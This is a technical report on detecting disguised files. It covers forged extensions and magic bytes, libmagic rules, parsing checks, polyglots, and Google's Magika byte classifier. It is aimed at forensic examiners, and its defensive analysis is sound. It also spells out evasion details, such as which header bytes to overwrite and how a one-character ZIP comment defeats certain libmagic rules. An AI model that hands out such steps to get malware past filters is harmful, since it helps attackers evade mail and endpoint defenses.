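# Identifying file types from raw bytes when metadata is forged, and explaining the result with LIME and SHAP

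## How files declare their type, and how the declaration is forged

File type identification means working out what format a file's data is in, such as a photograph, a spreadsheet, or a program. Operating systems use it to choose an application, mail services to block dangerous attachments, and forensic examiners to learn what a seized disk holds. The file's name or its first few bytes usually give the answer, but anyone who can write to the file can change both. An examiner who suspects this has to examine the rest of the content. One tool for this is a byte-level classifier, a trained model that takes raw byte values as input and returns a score for each type it was trained to recognize. LIME and SHAP, two general methods for explaining a model's output, then estimate which stretches of bytes raised or lowered the score.

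If somebody disputes the result, three questions need separate answers: whether the label is right, whether the explanation accurately describes the model, and whether someone disguised the file on purpose. They are separate because a correct label can come with a misleading explanation, and a file can be given the wrong name by accident.

### Bytes and declarations

A file is a sequence of bytes. Each byte has eight bits and so can hold a value from 0 to 255, which examiners usually write as two hexadecimal digits, 00 to FF. What the values mean depends on the format a program applies to them. A text editor displays the bytes 50 4B as the letters PK, while a program that reads them as a whole number gets 20,555 or 19,280, depending on which byte it takes first. A file's content type is the format its bytes actually follow. Metadata here means everything that declares a type, truly or falsely: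 the extension, the MIME type, the file-system record and the signature.

The extension is the end of the file's name, such as .docx. Windows uses it to pick the program that opens the file, so a bitmap image renamed from cat.bmp to cat.docx will not open correctly in Microsoft Word (St. Germain and Angichiodo, *Adversarial Networks and Machine Learning for File Classification*, 2023). A MIME type is a two-part label, such as image/png, that a web server or mail program sends with a file. The sending software often looks up the label from the extension, in which case a false extension produces a false MIME type too.

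File-system records are the operating system's index to a disk, listing each file's name, attributes and the location of its data. According to *SIFT* (2023), a study of classifying file fragments, these records are stored in the first few sectors of the storage device, where damage or reformatting can make them unavailable. The files' bytes may then survive on the disk with no record of which bytes belong to the same file.

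The signature, also called magic bytes, is a fixed byte sequence at a known place inside the file, usually at the very start, in the part called the header. It is harder to change by accident than a file name, but it does not guarantee the file's type. Amirani, Toorani and Beheshti (2008), in *A New Approach to Content-based File Type Detection*, note that plain text formats have no signature, nobody enforces the use of one, and the published lists do not fully agree. According to St. Germain and Angichiodo, the eight bytes D0 CF 11 E0 A1 B1 1A E1 can begin a file of any of five Microsoft Office types. A signature can also appear by chance. Every Windows program starts with the letters MZ, but a text file might too, so Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, a paper on Google's neural file classifier, treat such rules as necessary but never sufficient. They write that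 byte sequences lack an "intrinsic, trustworthy indicator" of their format.

### The first sixteen bytes of a PNG and a ZIP

Two formats will serve as examples: PNG, a common image format, and ZIP, a common archive format. A PNG image begins

`89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A 00 00 00 0D 49 48 44 52`

and a ZIP archive might begin

`50 4B 03 04 14 00 00 00 08 00 00 60 21 5C 3A 7F`

W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* and PKWARE's *ZIP File Format Specification* (2022) define what each part means. W3C is the web's main standards body, and PKWARE is the company that publishes the ZIP format.

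| File | Bytes | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A | Signature; the second to fourth bytes are the letters PNG |
| PNG | 00 00 00 0D | Length of the first block of data, or chunk: 13 bytes |
| PNG | 49 48 44 52 | Name of that chunk, IHDR, which holds the image's width, height and pixel format |
| ZIP | 50 4B 03 04 | Signature of a local file header, the record in front of each stored file |
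| ZIP | 14 00 | Version of the format needed to unpack it: 2.0 |
| ZIP | 00 00 | Flags; the lowest bit would be 1 if the stored file were encrypted |
| ZIP | 08 00 | Compression method 8, called Deflate |
| ZIP | 00 60 21 5C | Time and date of last change: noon on 1 January 2026 |
| ZIP | 3A 7F | First half of a four-byte checksum of the stored file |

All sixteen PNG bytes are the same in every valid PNG, because the IHDR chunk must come first and always has 13 bytes of data. In the ZIP, only the first four bytes are fixed, except that an empty archive consists of just a closing record and starts with 50 4B 05 06.

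Neither PNG nor ZIP links its signature to the data that follows. PNG ends every chunk with a checksum, a number computed from the chunk's name and data so that software can detect damage. The eight signature bytes are not part of any chunk, so someone can overwrite them and every checksum will still be correct. ZIP's checksums cover the stored files but not the header's signature.

### Containers and fragments

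A container, such as ZIP, is a format that holds other files. PKWARE lists DOCX, the format of Word documents, and JAR, the format of packaged Java programs, among the extensions that use ZIP. APK, the format of Android apps, also uses it. All three normally start with the bytes 50 4B 03 04. They differ in the names and contents of the files inside. For example, a Word document contains word/document.xml, while an Android app contains AndroidManifest.xml.

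Lists of signatures can hide the fact that a DOCX file is a ZIP archive. Algurashi (2022), in *A Novel Machine Learning Approach For File Fragments Classification*, gives the DOCX signature as 50 4B 03 04 14 00 06 00. In the ZIP format, the last four of these bytes are a version number and a pair of flags for fast compression. The signature would therefore match any archive written with those settings and miss a Word document written with others. "ZIP" and "DOCX" are both correct answers for a Word document, at different levels of detail. A benchmark may still mark one of them wrong if it counts them as separate types, as Fratantonio and colleagues do with ZIP, DOCX, JAR and APK.

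Examiners often have only part of a file. Disks store data in blocks, commonly of 512 or 4,096 bytes, and the blocks of one file may lie far apart. A block taken without the rest of its file is a fragment, and few fragments contain a signature. *MimeLens* (Bommarito, 2026), a paper on classifiers trained on pieces from random places in files, sampled 1,000 random 4,096-byte blocks from a test disk. Of the 995 that belonged to a file, 15 came from the start of one.

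### Six cases an examiner meets

Loss and falsification take a few recurring forms, and it matters which one is at hand, because each leaves different evidence behind.

| Case | Declarations lost | Declarations false | Does the file still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed file | None | Extension, and any MIME type taken from it | Yes, in the right program; a double click may start the wrong one |
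| Erased signature | Signature | None | Often not until someone restores the bytes |
| Signature replaced with another type's | The true signature | Signature, and usually the extension to match | Rarely as the false type; as the true type only in a tolerant program |
| Unrelated bytes in front | Signature at its expected place | None, unless the added bytes have a signature of their own | A ZIP usually does, a PNG does not |
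| Polyglot, valid as two types | Any sign of the second type | None, but they are incomplete | Yes, as either type |
| Encrypted content | Signature and structure of the original | The old extension, if the file keeps it | Only with the key |

Renaming is the mildest case because it leaves the content intact, along with any signature that contradicts the new name. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that studies attackers' methods, gives the example of a hidden PHP server program named test.gif. PHP code has no signature, so the clue is the missing GIF signature. The group's *T1036.007 Double File Extension* describes a variant in which the full name is accurate but the display misleads the user, because a program whose name ends in .txt.exe may appear on screen as .txt.

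Whether a file still opens after its signature is erased depends on the program reading it. W3C requires a valid PNG to begin with its signature, so a strict decoder will reject an image without it. Amirani and colleagues note that other files keep working after their magic bytes change. Because the PNG signature is constant, an examiner who has identified the type can restore the signature on a working copy. The width and height, stored a few bytes later, vary between images, so damage to them is harder to undo.

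In this report, a "forged header" is a signature that someone has deliberately replaced, changing the file's opening bytes so that it appears to be another type. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, includes this in *Masquerade File Type*, alongside changes to the extension and the contents. If a spreadsheet is given a JPEG signature, an image viewer will normally fail to display it because the rest of the file is still a spreadsheet, and that failure is useful to an examiner.

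Extra bytes in front of a file can be legitimate or malicious. A self-extracting ZIP, which the ZIP specification allows, includes a small unpacking program, usually placed before the archive. The archive still opens because a ZIP's index is at the end. Attackers have used the same layout. Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* describes a campaign in which the Head Mare group sent an attachment that looked like a ZIP but was a Windows program with a small archive added to the end.

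That attachment is also a polyglot. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, define a polyglot as a file that conforms to two or more format specifications at once. They call the type it presents as the overt format and the other the covert format. The program that opens the file determines which one takes effect. They found 15 attack chains that used polyglots, and 30 distinct samples, in public reports on real attacks. They excluded files that merely concealed encrypted instructions, since no standard program could read those instructions as a second format.

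In an older demonstration, which involves fraud rather than malware, a victim digitally signs a PDF that authorises a bank transfer. The same bytes are also a valid TIFF image showing a larger sum. Changing the file's extension after signing makes the bank see the larger sum, and the signature stays valid because the bytes are unchanged. Because the file is valid in both formats, it has no single correct type.

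How much encryption hides depends on where it is applied. An encrypted ZIP entry normally leaves the archive's signature in place and sets the flag bit in the table above, so an examiner can still identify the container but not the stored file. Encrypting a whole disk leaves blocks that look like random numbers. The content type of a block that once held JPEG data is now ciphertext, and no method that reads only the bytes can recover the original type.

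### Entropy, scores and accuracy

Entropy measures how random data looks by how evenly its bytes are spread across the 256 possible values. In bits per byte, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of bytes with a given value and the sum runs over the values that occur. A file of identical bytes scores 0, an even spread scores 8, and compressed and encrypted data both come close to 8. Small samples of truly random bytes fall short of 8 because chance leaves the values unevenly spread; 512 such bytes average about 7.6. Entropy also varies within a file. *Differential Area Analysis for Ransomware Attack Detection within Mixed File Datasets* (2021) gives the example of a low-entropy text header before a compressed body.

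A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of types. Neural classifiers commonly end with a function called softmax, which turns the model's raw outputs into positive numbers, one for each type, that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, but that is not always safe. A model can give a high score to a label that identifies nothing. Bommarito ran one model on 1,000 blocks from an encrypted disk, and it labelled 99.3% of them application/octet-stream, a MIME type that means little more than "binary data". Its average confidence across all the blocks was 0.935.

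Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the highest-scoring type is correct. It can hide poor performance on a particular type, so studies also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of files labelled PNG that are PNG, and recall is the share of PNG files that received the label. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R). With precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6, it is 0.72, a little below the ordinary average of 0.75. These measures depend on the mix of files in the test set and on the source of the correct labels. Fratantonio and colleagues gave each type roughly equal weight and advise users to reweight the results for their own mix of files. Bommarito took his labels from libmagic, a signature-based tool, and says his figures measure agreement with that tool, which does not establish that the labels are correct.

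### Missing metadata and forged metadata

When metadata is missing, as with a fragment from the middle of a file, a reformatted disk or an erased signature, the examiner has less evidence, and a careful tool can report the type as "unknown". Forged metadata is false evidence, and the tool may report a specific wrong type without any warning. Agreement between the extension and the signature is only weak evidence that they are genuine, since the same person could have written both.

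Neither condition proves intent, because disks fail and users rename files by mistake. St. Germain and Angichiodo list motives for deliberate concealment that range from getting malware past mail filters to protecting private data from criminals or an overreaching government.

Most research has studied missing metadata rather than forged metadata. *Scalpel3* (2026), a paper on recovering fragmented files, cites many studies on classifying fragments, the latest from 2026. Studies that discuss spoofing often test ordinary files. Amirani and colleagues write that changing the header cannot fool their method, which counts byte values over the whole file. This is reasonable for a large file, where a few altered bytes barely change the counts, but they did not test it on forged files. They used 30 files of each of six types, gathered from the web.

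Google's much larger test has a similar gap. Fratantonio and colleagues report an average F1 of 99% on 1.2 million files, but the declarations in those files mostly agreed with each other. To get clean labels, they sensibly included binary files only if their magic bytes matched their extension. They also excluded samples from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that had any antivirus warning, because flagged files are more likely to have a disguised type. Bommarito did alter headers, by zeroing the first 4, 16 or 64 bytes, randomising the first four, or adding 8 KB of unrelated data in front, but did not replace the true signature with another format's.

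## Running signature and structure checks, and where they fail

Before running a trained model on a suspect file, an examiner would normally match its bytes against published signature rules and try to parse it as the format it appears to be. Both checks take less effort than running the model, and another person can repeat them by hand. A forger can beat signature matching with as few as 16 bytes. Parsing is much harder to beat, but it works best on complete, undamaged files.

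### How libmagic matches a rule

The usual signature tool on Linux and BSD systems is the `file` command. Its engine, libmagic, takes most of its knowledge of formats from a database of rules. According to *magic(4)*, the manual page for version 5.46, each line of a rule has four parts: an offset in the file, a data type, a value to compare, and a message to print if the comparison succeeds. This is the PNG rule in the copy distributed with the operating system FreeBSD:

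`0   string   \x89PNG\x0d\x0a\x1a\x0a\x00\x00\x00\x0DIHDR   PNG image data`

libmagic goes to offset 0, reads 16 bytes, compares them with the string and prints "PNG image data" if all 16 match. They are the same 16 bytes that begin every valid PNG. A line starting with `>` comes next, and libmagic tries such lines only after the line above has matched. This one runs a further group of tests at offset 16, where a PNG stores its width and height, and prints the image's dimensions.

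An offset can also depend on the file's contents. FreeBSD's rule for recognising a JAR reads the length of the first stored file's name at byte 26 of the ZIP header, adds 30 for the fixed part of the header, and tests for hexadecimal CAFE at the resulting position. Java's packaging tool writes that marker, but a JAR made with a general ZIP program may lack it, and libmagic will then report an ordinary ZIP.

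Negative offsets count back from the end of the file. Zoulas (2018), in *Finding magic at end of files?*, says version 5.33 introduced them. They work only when libmagic can open a regular file on disk, so a mail filter that passes libmagic an attachment in memory may get a different result from an examiner who runs `file` on the saved copy.

The order of the rules matters because `file` normally stops at the first match. libmagic orders rules by strength, which depends mainly on the type and length of each rule's test, though a rule's author can adjust it. A bug report on the tool's mailing list, *Regression in Chrome extension detection*, describes a change to the ZIP rules that created a test with a strength of 71, enough to outrank several better rules. The `--keep-going` option is worth using on any suspect file because it makes `file` print the later matches too.

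libmagic tries binary patterns first. If none matches and the content looks like text, it works out the character encoding and tries the text patterns. If those fail on a file that isn't text, the answer is simply "data".

TrID and DROID work the same way but use different signature collections. TrID's definitions come from comparing many sample files of one type and keeping the bytes they share. Its output lists several candidate types with percentages. DROID, from the UK National Archives, uses the archive's PRONOM registry and returns a registry number, such as fmt/994 for Jeff's Image Format, a relative of GIF. PRONOM often assigns separate numbers to different versions of a format, which is useful to archivists.

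A signature match does not require a working file. Comments in FreeBSD's image rules mention test files named after DROID signatures, some only 28 bytes long. One rule excludes the 28-byte files by requiring a byte at offset 28.

### A ZIP archive disguised as a PNG

Suppose someone has a ZIP archive that holds one file, report.txt, which is 61,440 bytes long and compresses to 20,480. The archive is 20,598 bytes long and begins with the ZIP bytes shown in the previous section. The owner renames it holiday.png and overwrites the first eight bytes with the PNG signature, so that it now begins

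`89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A 08 00 00 60 21 5C 3A 7F`

A more careful forger would overwrite all 16 bytes with the constant opening of a PNG. The checks give these results:

| Check | 8 bytes replaced | 16 bytes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | PNG | PNG |
| Eight-byte signature alone | PNG | PNG |
| libmagic | ZIP | PNG |
| PNG structure | Fails at the first chunk | Fails at the first chunk |
| ZIP structure | One bad local header; the stored file is intact | One bad local header; the stored file is intact |

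The extension check reads only the file's name. If someone forges the signature to match the extension, a simple signature check gives the same file type, so a tool that looks for mismatches between the two doesn't flag the file.

libmagic does better against the first forgery. Its PNG rule fails because the ninth byte is 08 and not 00, and its usual ZIP rule fails because the letters PK have gone from the start. But a ZIP archive ends with a closing record, 22 bytes long if the archive has no comment, that starts with 50 4B 05 06. Górny (2022), in *Recognize ZIP archives with extra data prepended*, contributed a rule that tests for this record, since unpacking programs find archives that way. The rule's message is "Zip archive, with extra data prepended". The type is right but the description isn't, because the forger replaced bytes and added none.

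Górny's rule works only if the last two bytes of the file are zero, which means the archive has no comment. In the ZIP rules of FreeBSD (2021), an author notes the same weakness in an older test. A forger can evade both tests by adding a one-character comment, and libmagic will then probably return "data".

The second forgery satisfies the PNG rule, which outranks the ZIP rule because its test string is long. Binwalk, a program that searches data for embedded files, starts its PNG check from the same 16 bytes. If the remaining half of the ZIP's checksum is 5E C1, libmagic's rules produce the description "PNG image data, 1589706832 x 240, 0-bit grayscale, non-interlaced". The width comes from reading half of the checksum and half of a file size as one number. No PNG can have a bit depth of 0, and a width of 1.6 billion pixels is suspicious in a 20-kilobyte file. But many programs request only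 the MIME type from libmagic, and they would get image/png.

A PNG parser also reads the chain of chunks that should follow the signature. Each chunk has a four-byte length, a four-letter name, the data and a four-byte checksum. In the first forgery, the parser reads the first chunk's length as 134,217,824 bytes, over 6,000 times the size of the file, and the chunk's name contains no letters. In the second, the length and name are right, but the four bytes in the checksum's place are a zero byte and the letters "rep" from report.txt. They would match the chunk's real checksum by chance about once in four billion cases. Even if they matched, the next chunk would start inside the file name and have a length of 1,869,771,822 bytes.

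The ZIP check starts at the end of the file. The ZIP reader in Go's standard library, for instance, first finds the closing record, which gives the position of the central directory, the archive's index. The index entry for report.txt includes its compression method, checksum, compressed and uncompressed sizes, and the position of its local header, which is 0. The parser expects 50 4B 03 04 at that position but finds a PNG signature.

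A strict program stops at that point with an error. An examiner can continue, because the index has its own copy of most of the damaged fields and the forger didn't change the name's length at byte 26. The compressed data must start at byte 40. If it decompresses to exactly 61,440 bytes, and the checksum of those bytes matches the one in the index, the file is a ZIP archive with a forged header.

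The index also shows that the forger overwrote bytes rather than inserting them. It starts at byte 20,520 and is 56 bytes long, so it should end at byte 20,576, where the closing record begins. Inserting eight bytes in front would have moved everything along by eight and left a gap, unless somebody corrected the recorded positions. Random damage would produce the eight-byte PNG signature at a given place about once in 2⁶⁴ cases, so a person or a program almost certainly wrote it there, though we can't tell from the bytes which one did or why.

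### What the tools score on honestly labelled files

Fratantonio and colleagues also tested four existing tools on their 1.2 million files, which cover 113 types. The tools were `file`, run in both its default and MIME modes; TrID; exiftool, which began as a tool for images; and guesslang, a small neural model that recognises programming languages. The researchers counted a type as supported by a tool if the tool ever returned it.

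| Tool | Types supported | F1, binary | F1, text | F1, all supported | F1, all 113 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 97 | 92% | 67% | 84% | 72% |
| file, MIME mode | 91 | 96% | 68% | 88% | 70% |
| exiftool | 52 | 93% | 70% | 87% | 39% |
| TrID | 91 | 93% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| guesslang | 29 | – | 77% | 77% | 19% |

The binary, text and "all supported" columns cover only the types that each tool supports, which flatters exiftool in particular.

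The three general tools all score 100% on PNG, JPEG and PDF, which have long, distinctive signatures. They do much worse on ZIP, where `file` scores 56%, exiftool 39% and TrID 77%. This is probably because a tool that can't recognise a particular JAR or Android app labels it a ZIP, which counts as an error here. If `file` found every plain ZIP archive, its F1 of 56% would mean that only 39% of the files it labelled ZIP were plain archives.

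`file` also misses some formats that other tools identify much better. On DMG, Apple's disk image format, it scores 4% in MIME mode and 0% in default mode, against 77% for TrID. On PowerShell, a Windows scripting language that attackers often use, `file` scores 1% and guesslang 91%. The output mode can matter as much as the tool. On old Word documents, `file` scores 1% in default mode and 100% in MIME mode, probably because the default description gives only the container format that these documents share with old Excel files.

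Rules for text formats depend on typical phrases and punctuation, which an author can change without changing what the file does. In an example from Fratantonio and colleagues, `file` labels a short JavaScript program containing `_BUNDLE_START_TIME_ = "1";` as ASCII text. Removing the spaces around the equals sign changes the label to JavaScript, though the program runs the same way.

None of these scores measures resistance to forgery, because the test set left out binary files whose signature contradicted their extension. A tool that read only the first eight bytes could get a perfect score on PNG. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, consider tools such as `file` unsuitable for security work because changing the magic bytes easily subverts them. They did not test this, since their experiments concern source code and other text.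 The disguised ZIP suggests that they are broadly right, though how easy it is depends on the rule. For PNG, forging the eight bytes that most lists call the signature isn't enough.

### Reading a file as its candidate type

Parsing a file means reading its fields according to the format's rules. Decoding goes further and recovers the content, such as the pixels of an image or the files in an archive. For a PNG, a decoder checks the chunks, decompresses the image data and compares its size with the declared dimensions. A colour image of 100 by 50 pixels, with three bytes per pixel and no interlacing, must decompress to exactly 15,050 bytes, because each of its 50 rows has 300 bytes of colour and one byte identifying the filter.

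Decoding a whole file in this way often gives stronger evidence than any classifier's score. The score measures how closely the bytes resemble the classifier's training files, while a successful decode shows that many lengths, positions and checksums agree with each other. It also produces something a person can look at, and another examiner can repeat it with a different program. The checksums make an accidental match very unlikely, but they are easy to compute, so they don't stop someone from fooling a full PNG decoder by writing a real PNG, which is the only way to fool it.

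*Rhea* (Kim, Hong and Mannan, 2026) uses the same idea to detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Some ransomware encrypts only short stretches of each file. One pattern from the Black Basta family encrypts 64 bytes, skips 128 and repeats, which makes the damage hard to see in byte statistics.

Rhea's ZIP validator finds the closing record, central directory and local headers. It divides the archive into index data, stored files and bytes that belong to neither, then checks that the central directory and local headers agree. It then decompresses the stored files, opens any archives inside them, and tests whether text is valid UTF-8, the most common text encoding. Entropy alone would be a poor guide because it is high for both compressed and encrypted data.

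Kim and colleagues tested validation on 45 ZIP archives, 353 DOCX documents, 765 PDFs and 140 text files, encrypting between 64 and 512 bytes at a time with gaps of 128 bytes. Validation detected nearly all the altered files. Detectors based on entropy and on a chi-squared test, another measure of how evenly byte values are spread, got worse as the encrypted stretches became shorter. When the researchers encrypted single bytes, validation still caught every ZIP, DOCX and PDF, but only 95% of the text files, because an altered byte can still be valid UTF-8.

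Statistics alone performed poorly in a smaller test on one file of each of ten formats. When the simulated attack encrypted only the start of each file, Rhea's statistical first stage flagged all 80 encrypted blocks but also 32,957 healthy ones. The complete system raised no false alarms. Parsing explains only part of that improvement, because a single video made up 94% of the bytes in the sample, and Rhea does not parse videos or ordinary image files. For those, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole content, and compares it with a list of known files.

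Rhea also chooses its validator from the magic bytes and extension. This suits its purpose of detecting when a file of a known type stops being valid, but it would work poorly on the disguised ZIP. Rhea would treat holiday.png as an image, fail to find its hash on the list, and flag it just as it would a new holiday photograph. To identify a disguised file, an examiner should run the parsers for every plausible type, regardless of what the metadata indicates.

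### Where parsing fails

Most parsers need the parts of a file that a fragment lacks. A block from the middle of a large ZIP usually has neither a local header nor the central directory. Its compressed data is also hard to decompress on its own, because Deflate refers back to data up to 32 kilobytes earlier. Some fragments contain a complete PNG chunk with a correct checksum, which is good evidence, but an examiner can't count on finding one.

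Damage causes a similar problem in otherwise complete files. One wrong bit makes a checksum fail, and a ZIP that lost its last few hundred bytes in a broken download has no usable index. A failed parse therefore doesn't rule the type out. It helps to know where the parser stopped. The first forgery fails as a PNG at byte 8, whereas in a damaged photograph the parser might read hundreds of good chunks before the first bad one.

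A successful parse can also mislead if the parser is too tolerant. Everyday programs often skip errors so that users can open imperfect files, so an image viewer may display a picture even when part of the file is not image data. Even strict parsers have to accept what the format allows. Kim and colleagues point out that ZIP and PDF both permit bytes that no part of the structure accounts for, and an attacker can hide encrypted data there while keeping the file valid. They suggest that security-sensitive organisations require files without such gaps, which works only if the software that writes the files leaves none.

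Those gaps also make polyglots possible. Someone could leave a real photograph intact and add a ZIP archive after its final chunk. A PNG decoder normally stops at the end of the image, and a ZIP reader starts from the end of the file, so both succeed. This is a better disguise than the forged header because holiday.png would now open as a normal photograph. Running both parsers would expose the archive, as would a PNG parser that reports leftover bytes.

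Some formats have too little grammar for parsing to identify them. Raw audio is a series of numbers, so any bytes will play as noise. Encrypted data written in Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes with 64 common characters, is valid text. PHP treats everything outside its special tags as text to print, so a PHP parser will accept a shopping list as a valid program. This makes the hidden server program in the previous section harder to catch by parsing.

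## Classifying a whole file from sampled windows

A trained classifier can classify files that parsing can't, such as a script in a language with no signature. Google's Magika does this in a few milliseconds because it reads a small, fixed number of bytes regardless of file size. Google has replaced the model since Fratantonio and colleagues described it in 2024, but their paper still has the fullest account of how such a model works.

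### From 1,536 bytes to 113 scores

Before its owner disguised it, the ZIP archive from the previous section was 20,598 bytes long and held one compressed text file. The 2024 model strips any whitespace from both ends of the file, then takes one 512-byte window each from the start, the exact centre and the end. The first window contains the archive's 40-byte local header and 472 bytes of compressed data, and the middle one contains only compressed data. The last contains 434 bytes of compressed data, the 56-byte index and the 22-byte closing record. So 118 of the 1,536 sampled bytes describe the archive's structure, and the other 1,418 are compressed data, which looks almost random.

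The model receives each byte as an integer from 0 to 255. If a file is too short to fill the windows, the number 256 fills the gaps. The model replaces each integer with a vector, a list of 128 numbers learned in training. A given byte value has the same vector wherever it occurs. The model then joins the vectors of four neighbouring bytes into a chunk of 512 numbers.

| Step | Arrangement | Numbers in total |
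|---|---|---|
| Three windows | 3 × 512 | 1,536 |
| A vector for each byte | 1,536 × 128 | 196,608 |
| Four-byte chunks | 384 × 512 | 196,608 |
| Two dense layers | 384 × 256 | 98,304 |
| Global max pooling | 256 | 256 |
| Softmax | 113 | 113 |

Regrouping the bytes into chunks keeps the same 196,608 numbers. Two dense layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, each produce 256 values for every chunk. Each layer applies the same weights to every chunk. For each of the 256 values, global max pooling keeps only the highest one found in any chunk. A last dense layer turns the results into one score for each of 113 types, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1.

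The model's size confirms that the chunks share their weights. With sharing, the layers need about 259,000 weights, or 1.04 MB at four bytes each, which is close to the 1 MB that Fratantonio and colleagues report. Separate weights for every chunk would take up far more space.

### What max pooling loses

Because a maximum doesn't depend on order, shuffling the 384 chunks in the published design would leave the 256 pooled values and the scores unchanged. The model could detect that 50 4B 03 04 occurs in one of its windows, but not that it occurs at byte 0, which is what a libmagic rule checks. The paper doesn't discuss or test this limitation. The model also couldn't count matches, because one strong match has the same effect as fifty.

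The order of bytes within a chunk survives pooling, so alignment matters. The 16 constant bytes that open a PNG fill exactly four chunks. The closing record of the ZIP archive starts 490 bytes into the last window, and because 490 is not a multiple of four, its signature, 50 4B 05 06, is split across two chunks. The first half shares a chunk with the last two letters of "report.txt", and the second half starts the next chunk. After pooling, the model has no direct record that the halves were adjacent. This split happens in every ZIP archive without a comment, because the closing record is then always 22 bytes long.

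The paper doesn't say whether layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, uses separate weights for each position. If it does, the same four bytes could produce different values at the start and end of a file, and those values would carry some information about position.

### Thresholds and the generic labels

Magika returns a specific file type only if that type's score reaches its threshold. Otherwise, it returns the generic label TXT if the top-scoring type is a text format, or UNKNOWN if it is binary. Fratantonio and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type because they found that a score of 0.80 was enough to trust the label HTML but gave poor accuracy for PDF. Using 10,000 validation files per type, they chose the threshold that found the most files of that type while 99% of the files given that label were really of that type.

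The rule for combining scores and thresholds has changed. In an invented example, a file scores 0.60 for JAR, which has a threshold of 0.90, and 0.35 for ZIP, which has a threshold of 0.30. The 2024 paper's rule picks the highest-scoring type among those that meet their thresholds, so it would return ZIP. The code in *akuna_infer/model.rs*, an independent reimplementation of the current model, tests only the highest-scoring type, so it would return UNKNOWN.

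The 99% precision applies to a collection with equal numbers of every type. If the model finds all 10,000 validation files of some type, it can make about 100 false matches among the 1.12 million other files and still reach that precision. At the same error rate, a disk with 100 files of that type and a million others would produce about 90 false matches, so nearly half the files given that label would be mislabeled. An examiner looking for a rare type should check each match by other means.

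Users can also relax the thresholds. Google's documentation, *Magika Concepts*, lists three modes: high-confidence, medium-confidence and best-guess. It describes separate output fields for the model's label, which is mainly for debugging, and the tool's final answer. An examiner should record both, along with the score, the mode and the version. If a model label of PNG narrowly missed its threshold, the tool might answer "Unknown binary data" instead, and an explanation of the PNG score would not explain that answer.

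### Accuracy and use

This table splits Magika's average F1 of 99% into binary and text file types. The gains are in percentage points over the best existing tool for each row, first on the types that tool supports and then on all 113 types.

| Types | Magika's F1 | Gain, supported types | Gain, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 4 | 9 |
| Text | 99% | 22 | 47 |
| Overall | 99% | 12 | 27 |

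Signature tools already scored 100% on PNG, JPEG and PDF, so Magika could not improve on them. Among binary formats, its improvement was largest for types that share a signature or lack a good rule. Magika scored 99% on plain ZIP, 98% on JAR and 99% on Android apps, without unpacking any of them. It probably relies on the names of the stored files, which a ZIP keeps uncompressed in its headers and index. Its weakest results were on plain text (84%), Markdown (92%) and HTML (94%).

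Fratantonio and colleagues also split the test set into ten random parts and got an average accuracy of 99.19%, varying by only 0.03 points. This rules out a lucky choice of test files, but not an error that all ten parts share, such as a bias in how the researchers chose or labelled the files.

Gmail uses Magika to enforce its rules on attachments and to decide which malware scanner should examine a file. The researchers estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to scanners for Microsoft Office documents that would otherwise have missed them. VirusTotal runs it on every submission and shows the result beside those of other tools. Fratantonio and colleagues write on the project's current page that Google Drive and Safe Browsing also use Magika, and that it processes hundreds of billions of files a week in total.

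Use on this scale shows that the model is fast and that Google finds it worth running, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the true type of most of those files. A wrong label also does less harm when it only sends a file to the wrong scanner than when it appears in a forensic report. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that Google has deployed a version in Gmail that is harder to fool with deliberate byte changes, so the model there is no longer the one the public can download.

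### What the training files teach about signatures

Fratantonio and colleagues trained the 2024 model on 24 million files that they collected by extension from GitHub and VirusTotal. They filtered these files for matching signatures and antivirus warnings, as they did the test files.

As a result, a binary file's signature never contradicted its label in training. The training data contained no ZIP archive with a PNG signature and the label ZIP, for example, so the model had no examples showing that a signature can be false. For a format like PNG, the model could classify nearly every training file correctly by recognising a few opening chunks.

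This doesn't prove that the model depends on signatures. Word documents, Android apps and plain archives all start with the same four bytes, so the model must have learned to use other parts of the file to separate them. What it learned might still work when the header is forged. But it learned this from archives with genuine openings, and only a test on altered files can show how it weighs a false signature at the start against an index at the end.

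The training did mix types in one way, through CutMix, a technique from image recognition that replaces part of one training sample with the matching part of another and divides the label between the two in proportion. Applied to bytes, it could produce a sample that starts as a PNG, continues as a ZIP, and is labeled mostly as ZIP. The researchers used CutMix at a rate of 5% and saw no significant gain in accuracy on their validation files, but those files had genuine signatures, so the result is little evidence of how CutMix affects accuracy on forged ones.

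The examples for UNKNOWN have a similar limitation. They were strings of random bytes, intended to give the model an alternative for formats it wasn't trained on. But an unfamiliar format has structure. It may include a header, a table of offsets and readable names, and so look more like a known format than like random bytes. The model therefore seems more likely to return UNKNOWN for an encrypted file than for, say, a saved game in an unfamiliar format.

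The training does make the model immune to renaming, the simplest disguise, because the file's name is not part of its input.

### The current model

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes the first stable version, released in November 2025. It recognises more than 200 types and can separate some that the 2024 model merged, such as C from C++ and JavaScript from TypeScript. Labelling a TypeScript file as JavaScript, which was correct under the old scheme, is now an error, which is one reason to record the Magika version. The training data grew to more than 3 terabytes uncompressed. For rare formats, Google made synthetic examples by using its Gemini language model to translate existing files from one format to another. Google doesn't say in the announcement whether it kept the earlier filters on signatures and antivirus warnings.

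The code of a later release, Google's *magika 1.1.0*, no longer uses a middle window. It reads a block from each end of the file and strips the whitespace. It then keeps 1,024 bytes from each end, according to the documentation of a version for the Elixir language, which makes 2,048 integers in all. If a file is very short, or its first block is only whitespace, the code skips the model and checks whether the block is valid UTF-8 text. It then returns TXT or UNKNOWN, so there is no model score for LIME or SHAP to explain.

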